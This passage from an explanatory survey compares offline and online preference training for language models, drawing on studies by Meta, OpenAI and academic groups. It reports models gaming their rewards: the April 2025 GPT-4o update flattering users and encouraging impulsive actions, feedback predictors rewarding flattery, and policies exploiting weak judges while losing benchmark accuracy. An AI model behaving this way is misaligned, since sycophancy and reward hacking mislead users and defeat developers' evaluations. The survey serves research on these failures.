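Their starting method was Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for every possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. This is risky with fixed data. Suppose three words are each worth 1, but the model's estimates are 0.6, 1.1 and 1.9. It picks the third because it overestimates that word the most. An online learner would try the word, receive less reward than estimated and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't test its choice.

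Without further restraint, the resulting chatbot asked a question and used the maximum 30 tokens in every turn, and it wrote phrases such as "where did you say to me?". To prevent this, Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from a pretrained language model, like the penalty in RLHF. They also made the estimates of future reward more pessimistic by running the network several times with different parts switched off at random and keeping the lowest prediction.

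Ninety paid workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a total between 5 and 35. Plain Q-learning scored 11.9, and the best version with the KL penalty scored 14.7. The penalty helped only relative to other offline methods. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the original language model, but their quality ratings were no higher.

*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) was a larger study with a more discouraging result. It used 45,179 exchanges, after filtering out profanities and invalid messages. The original language model scored 16.0 in total, while the best chatbot trained on the full combination of rewards scored 12.2. The biggest difference was in diversity, because the trained chatbots repeated themselves. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the chatbots concentrated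 on a narrow set of high-reward conversations because the log was small.

In the log, conversation length, one of the rewards used in 2019, was no greater for upvoted responses than for others. A chatbot trained on the votes alone didn't receive more upvotes from new users than chatbots trained on other signals.

These were small recurrent networks that people rated poorly even before reinforcement learning, so their scores are weak evidence about modern chatbots. The two main difficulties remain: the model can exploit the reward, and the log is too narrow to show when it does. More recent work often replaces Q-learning with something closer to fine-tuning. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to recorded conversations that earned higher rewards. It reports large gains over ordinary fine-tuning and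 DPO, but on short question-answering conversations of fixed length.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

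GPT-4o still wrote new responses during reinforcement learning, so its policy was not trained offline. But the ratings came from reactions to answers ChatGPT had already given. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned those ratings into scores for new responses.

The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a candid one, while a reward based on ratings scores it 2 points higher. The candid answer leads by 0.25 points if the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.5 if they make up half.

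OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. Its assessment was also early, published a week after the release. In an initial statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's tests on recorded datasets for maths, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results.

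The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The fix was quick because the company still had the old model and didn't have to retrain the new one.

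### How Meta limited the use of user signals

Nie and colleagues wanted to increase engagement, so user reactions were an obvious source of rewards. Their public chatbots logged millions of interactions, and the team trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, send a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with the team's main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' comparisons.

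Nie and colleagues still decided against using these predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because they found four biases that a policy could exploit:

- Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, next to phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good day". The predictor learned to reward flattery, which the researchers compare to the problem with GPT-4o.
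- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role play and image generation. The predictor could score well by recognising the type of request without judging the answer.
- The predictor relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, which the latest response couldn't change.

The team kept only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, and used them as extra scores in rejection sampling. This limits the damage from a biased predictor, because the predictor only helps choose among a few responses that a model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the policy can keep changing over thousands of updates until it produces responses that the predictor overrates.

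The logs contributed more as a source of prompts. Meta's researchers removed near-duplicates, limited each character to 3% of the sample, and required at least 10% of the conversations to be at their first turn. Annotators then compared new model responses to these prompts. This provides some of the comparisons that a log lacks, although the annotators may not share the preferences of the users who wrote the prompts.

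### Noise in clicks

Advertising is a simpler setting, because a company can show different texts for the same product to different people at random. The developer then has reactions to several texts, with no long conversation to complicate them. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) used such a test to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write product titles for Alibaba's shopping platform, but random noise in the clicks was still a serious problem.

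Suppose 6% of viewers click on one title and 5% click on another. If 100 people see each title, the second will get more clicks about a third of the time, and a preference pair built from those counts would have the wrong label. With 10,000 viewers each, this mistake would be rare, but few products attract that many people in a two-week test.

Chen and colleagues trained DPO models on pairs from products with different numbers of page views and tested them on separate, heavily viewed products. Models trained on products with at most 100 views ranked 52.3% of test pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Those trained on products with 101 to 500 views ranked 54.9% correctly, and those trained on products with more than 500 views ranked 57.6% correctly.

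To find the more reliable pairs, the researchers repeated the test on a second group of users, with the same titles and traffic. They gave a pair full weight in training if its title beat the human-written one in both groups, and half weight if the result didn't repeat. They also gave more weight to pairs with larger differences in click rate. The table compares the resulting titles with human-written ones in a new A/B test.

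| Training | Products where the model's title won | Change in average click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with reliability weights | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO with reliability and size weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

An earlier DPO model, trained on 50,000 pairs, had won for only 42.1% of products. Chen and colleagues blame noisy labels, but noise can't be the whole explanation, because standard DPO later reached 56.0% with 500,000 pairs and a better method of writing candidate titles. After full deployment, the click rate rose by 1.11%.

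A chatbot developer would find it harder to repeat this check, because few users send exactly the same prompt after the same conversation, whereas thousands of shoppers can see the same title. Repeating the check also removes only random error, so a misleading title that reliably attracts clicks will win again with the second group.

### What a developer can test before release

A developer can have a new model respond to recorded prompts and check the responses for known faults. Meta's team measured false refusals, broken formatting, repeated phrases and violations of a character's instructions, and also ran standard benchmarks for knowledge, maths and code. Such tests can stop a bad release, but they find only the faults that someone thought to measure, as OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test showed.

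Predicting how users will react is harder. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated how often their reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the previous version's. They did this separately for prompts from internal testers and from public users. The table compares these win rates with the results of seven-day A/B tests for the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024.

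| Version | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
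| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts but the worst result for depth, a case of over-optimisation. The researchers then set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. But version 14 exceeded that limit and had the largest gain in breadth. In this small sample, the gap between win rates on user prompts and internal prompts is a better warning sign of over-optimisation, because only version 12 won easily on user prompts but lost clearly on internal ones.

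Of the eight versions, six improved both breadth and depth, one improved only breadth, and one improved only depth. On each measure, only five gains were statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. Better training on feedback doesn't explain all the gains, because version 9 also introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by about 1.7% in a test against text-only chat.

The reward models behind such win rates also go out of date. Meta trained one on comparisons collected up to September 2024. It matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of September's pairs from recorded conversations, but on only 57.2% of October's. Adding the October comparisons to its training data raised the second figure to 72.1%. An offline evaluation that uses a reward model even a month old may therefore misjudge the current chatbot.

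Noisy test labels can also hide real progress. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user traffic. Training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

An A/B test supplies the reactions missing from old logs, because people respond to the new model's own answers. It also captures how those answers affect the rest of the conversation. Because users are assigned to models at random, a large enough test can separate the model's effect from differences between users. Reweighting an old log can't replace such a test once the new model's answers differ greatly from the old model's.

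An A/B test covers only the outcomes the company measures, over the period it chooses. A week of higher engagement doesn't show that people received better advice or were glad a month later that they had used the chatbot more. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase in which users could volunteer to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

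## How much is lost against online training, and how much fresh data recovers it?

An A/B test shows how people react to a new model's answers, but no developer could run one after every training update. Online RLHF instead uses a frozen reward model to score the answers, although that model learned from the same recorded comparisons that an offline method could use directly. Even so, online training has outperformed offline training in most direct tests. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason affects how much of the advantage a developer can get without a full online run.

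### Why the two methods should tie

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, state the puzzle in terms of information. According to the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing a dataset can't add information to it. Fitting a reward model to preference pairs can therefore only lose information, and sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer.

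Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two methods reach the same policy under idealised conditions, as the derivation of DPO suggests. The theorem covers any preference dataset, however small or unrepresentative. It assumes that both methods find the exact optimum, that the network can represent the best policies, and that the reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit rewards. Song and colleagues' guarantee, which favours RLHF over DPO, is consistent with the theorem because it doesn't meet the last assumption. It relies on a reward model with bounded scores, while a policy's implicit rewards can exceed any bound. If online training does better in practice, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail.

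### A test that changed only the sampling

Tang and colleagues measured the gap by training policies with IPO's squared loss, offline on recorded responses and online on the policy's own samples. Like Gao and colleagues in their study of over-optimisation, they used a "golden" model in place of human raters. Theirs was a preference model with 11 billion parameters, which they used to relabel four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

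The researchers trained the offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to judge pairs of responses from the current policy. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters. The researchers then used the golden model to compare each trained policy's responses with those of a strong fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

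Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. They did not try to equalise compute, and online training uses much more of it. With both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

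Poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap. The online runs all used the same settings, while the offline results pooled runs with different learning rates, strengths of regularisation and training lengths. The recorded responses also resembled the starting model's own, because supervised fine-tuning had included both responses from every pair. But the experiment was artificial in other ways. The test prompts came from the training data, the models were much smaller than current chatbots, and one model with consistent preferences replaced a varied group of people.

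### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Train offline on shuffled data from an online run | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The recorded responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Slightly better than the SFT model, with a low win rate |
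| Policies classify pairs less accurately than preference models do | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Policies are less accurate, but their accuracy doesn't predict their win rate |
| The loss is at fault because it contrasts two responses | Train only on the better response in each pair | The gap disappears on Chatbot Arena but remains elsewhere |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrinks slowly but remains |

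To test coverage, the researchers saved every batch from an online run, including the preference model's labels. Training on those batches in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model and the data are the same. When the researchers shuffled the batches, the offline policy still had every response and label that the online policy had used, but it did much worse on most of the data. Neither coverage nor label quality can explain that difference, because both were identical.

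The shuffled data no longer matched the policy's progress. A pair from step 3,000 compares two responses that the policy was likely to write at that point. If the pair appears at step 10, the policy may almost never write either one, so learning to rank them does little to improve its usual responses. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply beyond a certain level.

Better responses didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in each pair and the golden model label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs did far worse than the policy that had written them. Existing theory predicts that the trained policy should do better than the one that wrote its data, but it usually assumes that the writing policy could have produced every possible response. The researchers suspect that this assumption fails.

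In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the most useful offline pairs included at least one response from the SFT model. A large difference in quality was not enough when both responses came from later policies. Olmo 3 is a counterexample, since its reasoning model improved with DPO on pairs written entirely by two Qwen models. Olmo 3's model was about nine times as large as Tang and colleagues' policy, and the responses in its pairs differed extremely in quality, but neither project tested whether these factors explain the different result.

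The classification results show that a policy can learn its training data well without writing better responses. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the recorded pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.

For example, suppose a policy gives answer A 60% of the time, B 39%, and C and D 0.5% each. Suppose also that every recorded comparison is between C and D, and C is always preferred. Making C a hundred times as likely as D then gives perfect accuracy on that data but leaves 99% of the policy's output unchanged. An online learner mostly compares A with B. If A is better, moving probability from B to A improves the answers people see, even if the policy never learns to rank C and D.

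The online policies were still far from ideal. An ideal policy would give better responses higher probabilities relative to the reference model, so it could rank its own samples accurately. None of the policies, online or offline, ranked their own samples significantly better than chance.

Two of the tests suggest that coverage matters more in some cases. When the policy copied the better response in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With IPO, larger policies benefited more from shuffled data on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training caught up much more slowly, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would eventually close the gap.

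Two other 2024 studies also found that on-policy sampling matters. Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, focusing on improving PPO's implementation. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues examined when fresh responses help in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. By Tang and colleagues' account of that second study, online methods had no clear advantage when the offline data already covered the responses that the reward model scored highest. In that case, the policy has less need to search for better responses.

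### Is a reward model easier to learn than a policy?

Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and they argue this can be true for networks as well as human raters. Judging a summary might only require checking that it covers the main point, invents no facts and is short, but writing a good summary of any text is much harder. Preference pairs may contain enough information to learn the rule for judging summaries, but not the policy for writing them.

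On this account, RLHF first learns a fairly simple reward and then searches for a policy that scores well on it, while DPO searches among all the policies that fit the recorded choices, including complicated ones that fit them for the wrong reasons. This is compatible with the theorem because the theorem describes exact optima, whereas with limited data a network may learn a simple function more easily than a complicated one, even if it can represent both.

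Swamy and colleagues tested the competing explanations on summarisation with Pythia models. They used DPO as the optimiser for both the online and offline methods, and started the reward model and the policy from the same SFT checkpoint. They report evidence against three of these explanations: that online training stays closer to the reference model, that on-policy samples make optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. They say these factors are hard to rule out completely, but they found the least evidence against their own hypothesis.

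That hypothesis alone can't explain Tang and colleagues' shuffling result. A separate preference model labelled every shuffled pair, so the labels already reflected whatever simple rule that model had learned, but the policy still needed the pairs in roughly the right order. The two findings are consistent if a reward model learns preferences more easily and fresh samples then help turn those preferences into better writing.

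### What a separate preference model adds

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* argues that earlier work overlooked the quality of the reward model. The researchers trained Pythia models on about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They compared the implicit rewards of a DPO policy with those from an explicit preference model, a separate network of the same size that gives each response a single score.

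The explicit model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit model and was better at identifying the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. One reason may be that the implicit model can memorise individual labels more easily. When the researchers flipped labels at random, it could memorise all of them, while the explicit model's accuracy stayed at chance.

The two models' output layers differ greatly in size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an internal state of 2,560 numbers, a policy's output layer has 128 million weights, while a layer that produces one score has 2,560. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because training also changes the rest of each network.

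The researchers used this finding to design an offline method called DP3O. They fit an explicit preference model to the recorded pairs, then train the policy towards its estimated probabilities. If $\hat p$ is the estimated chance that a rater would prefer the recorded winner, the policy's target is:

$$q = \alpha + (1 - \alpha)\hat p$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much weight the original label keeps, and DP3O becomes ordinary DPO when $\alpha$ is 1. If $\hat p$ is 0.73 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the target is 0.784, and the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.29. DPO pushes that difference towards infinity when a pair has only one label.

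The table compares DP3O with DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO. In each round, the policy generated eight responses to every prompt in a new third of the dataset, and training used the responses that the explicit model ranked best and worst.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against recorded chosen responses | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
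| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | 41.2% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | 61.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 hours in total |

The researchers describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, with about 42% less training time. But in this experiment DP3O closed only half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took 68% longer than ordinary DPO. A better preference model therefore seems to explain part of iterative DPO's advantage. The rest could come from fresh responses or from choosing the best and worst of eight.

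The benefit also depended on where the soft labels came from, as DP3O did worse with probabilities from an implicit preference model than with those from an explicit one. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DP3O's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama 3, DP3O had a higher adjusted score than DPO (19.3% against 18.2%) but a slightly lower unadjusted one (15.3% against 15.5%).

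### When a live reward model becomes a target

Iterative training lost its lead when the researchers flipped many of the preference labels. With 30% flipped, DP3O averaged 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, DP3O still averaged 39.9% and DPO 37.6%, but iterative DPO fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third. The preference model had learned so little from the noisy labels that using it to judge fresh responses made the policy worse.

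Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, also found that offline DPO did better than online DPO, this time with a reward model from outside the project. For each prompt, EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, wrote 64 responses, and the reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen response and one about two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more.

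Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training created a feedback loop. Suppose, for example, that a reward model overrates any answer that ends with an offer of further help, and 1% of the policy's responses end that way. If this ending is enough to make a response win, it will appear in 15% of the chosen responses when the developer picks the best of 16. An offline run keeps training on those same responses. In an online run, the policy might start using the ending in 10% of its responses, and it would then appear in 81% of the newly chosen ones. Training on those would make the ending even more common.

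The Danish result is weak evidence that this happened. To save compute, the online version used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 16 is about 1.8. The online version's pairs may therefore have been less useful. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as suggestive, since they tested one online method in one language.

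The offline pairs also came from the model that the policy started from. Multilingual DPO improved EuroLLM's scores by an average of 0.4 points across seven languages when it used EuroLLM's own responses, but by only about 0.2 points when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the responses. But the other model was also weaker, so the quality of its responses could explain the difference too.

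In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how a weak judge can mislead online training. They ran online DPO on several small models and used an older model, DeBERTa, to judge harmlessness. Some policies beat their starting model in more than 90% of DeBERTa's comparisons while losing over 10 percentage points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. With stronger reward models as judges, the apparent gains were smaller and benchmark accuracy fell less.

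Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate on the policy's new responses during online training. An offline policy can also learn a reward model's mistakes, but it can't give the reward model new responses that exploit them. The risk of such exploitation in online training grows when the reward model starts out inaccurate, the policy moves far from its starting point, or no independent judge checks the policy's responses.

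### How fresh must the responses be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that writes the responses. In the offline runs, the starting version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote every response. They updated the writing model after every training step in the online runs, and every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the semi-online runs.

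For maths, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained on a randomly chosen correct answer paired with an incorrect one. For chat, an outside reward model scored responses to 1,000 user requests, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The researchers also tested GRPO with an update after every step.

| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
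|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

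On maths, updating every 100 steps closed the gap between offline and online DPO, within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, updating every 10 steps closed about 95% of it. The Arena-Hard results depend more on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, updating every 10 steps closed 93% of the gap. With GPT-4o, it closed only 39%, but updating every five steps closed 95%. Responses can therefore be somewhat out of date, but how out of date they can be depends on the task and how the developer measures quality.

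This is strong evidence that fresh responses themselves matter. The offline and online DPO runs used the same labeling method, so a better preference model can't explain the difference. The offline responses were also on-policy when training began, so the runs differed mainly in whether later responses kept up with the policy. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling did no harm, and with Kim and colleagues' theoretical result, described earlier, which allows the data to be updated in batches.

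The chat results also show that online training with an outside reward model doesn't always fail. Lanchantin and colleagues chose which version to test by its length-adjusted reward on separate prompts. When different language models judged the responses, online training still did far better than offline DPO. These judges may share some of the reward model's preferences, though. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since the same online DPO model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 83.1% with GPT-4 as judge and 60.1% with GPT-4o.

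DPO suits this middle ground because its loss doesn't require responses from the latest policy. GRPO is designed for samples from the current policy, and Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fully online because they considered its behaviour with older responses poorly understood.

### Choosing which new pairs to label

A developer with fresh responses may not be able to afford labels for all of them. Active selection is meant to choose the pairs that will teach the model most. Oh and colleagues compared one such method with random selection, using the same number of labelled pairs for both. The active method first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs whose implicit rewards differed most.

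Oh and colleagues tested active selection of response pairs on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from DeBERTa to several versions of GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. They suggest that responses sampled from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough for random selection to work well.

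Active selection sometimes prevented a large loss of benchmark accuracy in the weakest model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained on harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection but barely changed with active selection. The random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, so a few failed runs could account for much of the average drop. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for the stronger models.

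The study tested only one selection method, so it doesn't rule out others. Zhu and colleagues, for example, suggest choosing comparisons that the existing data measure poorly. The 20-fold delay would matter less if people labelled the pairs, because their time could cost more than the extra computing. But a developer would still need evidence that the selected pairs were more useful than random ones.

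### What each step towards online training costs

DP3O improves offline training without generating any new responses, by adding a separate preference model. HyPO generates new responses but doesn't need to score them. Iterative DPO has to generate and score new responses, and in the DP3O experiment its three rounds took nearly three times as long as ordinary DPO.

Semi-online training needs hardware to generate responses throughout the run. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in their separate maths and chat experiments. Olmo 3 needed more hardware for generation than for training because its reasoning responses were long. A larger reward model may improve the result, but Tang and colleagues note that it also takes more compute.

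Updating the writing model less often makes the work easier to organise. If the model changes only every 10 training steps, the developer can generate responses for all 10 steps in parallel instead of waiting for an update after each one.

Training data can be refreshed much less often when people have to label it. A run of 1,500 steps that updates its responses every 10 steps would need 150 batches of labels. Updating every 100 steps would reduce this to 15, still more than the six rounds that Interconnects counted for Llama 3.1. Lanchantin and colleagues tested the 100-step interval only on maths, where a program could label the answers immediately. For chat, their longest interval was 10 steps, which would be difficult to maintain with human raters.
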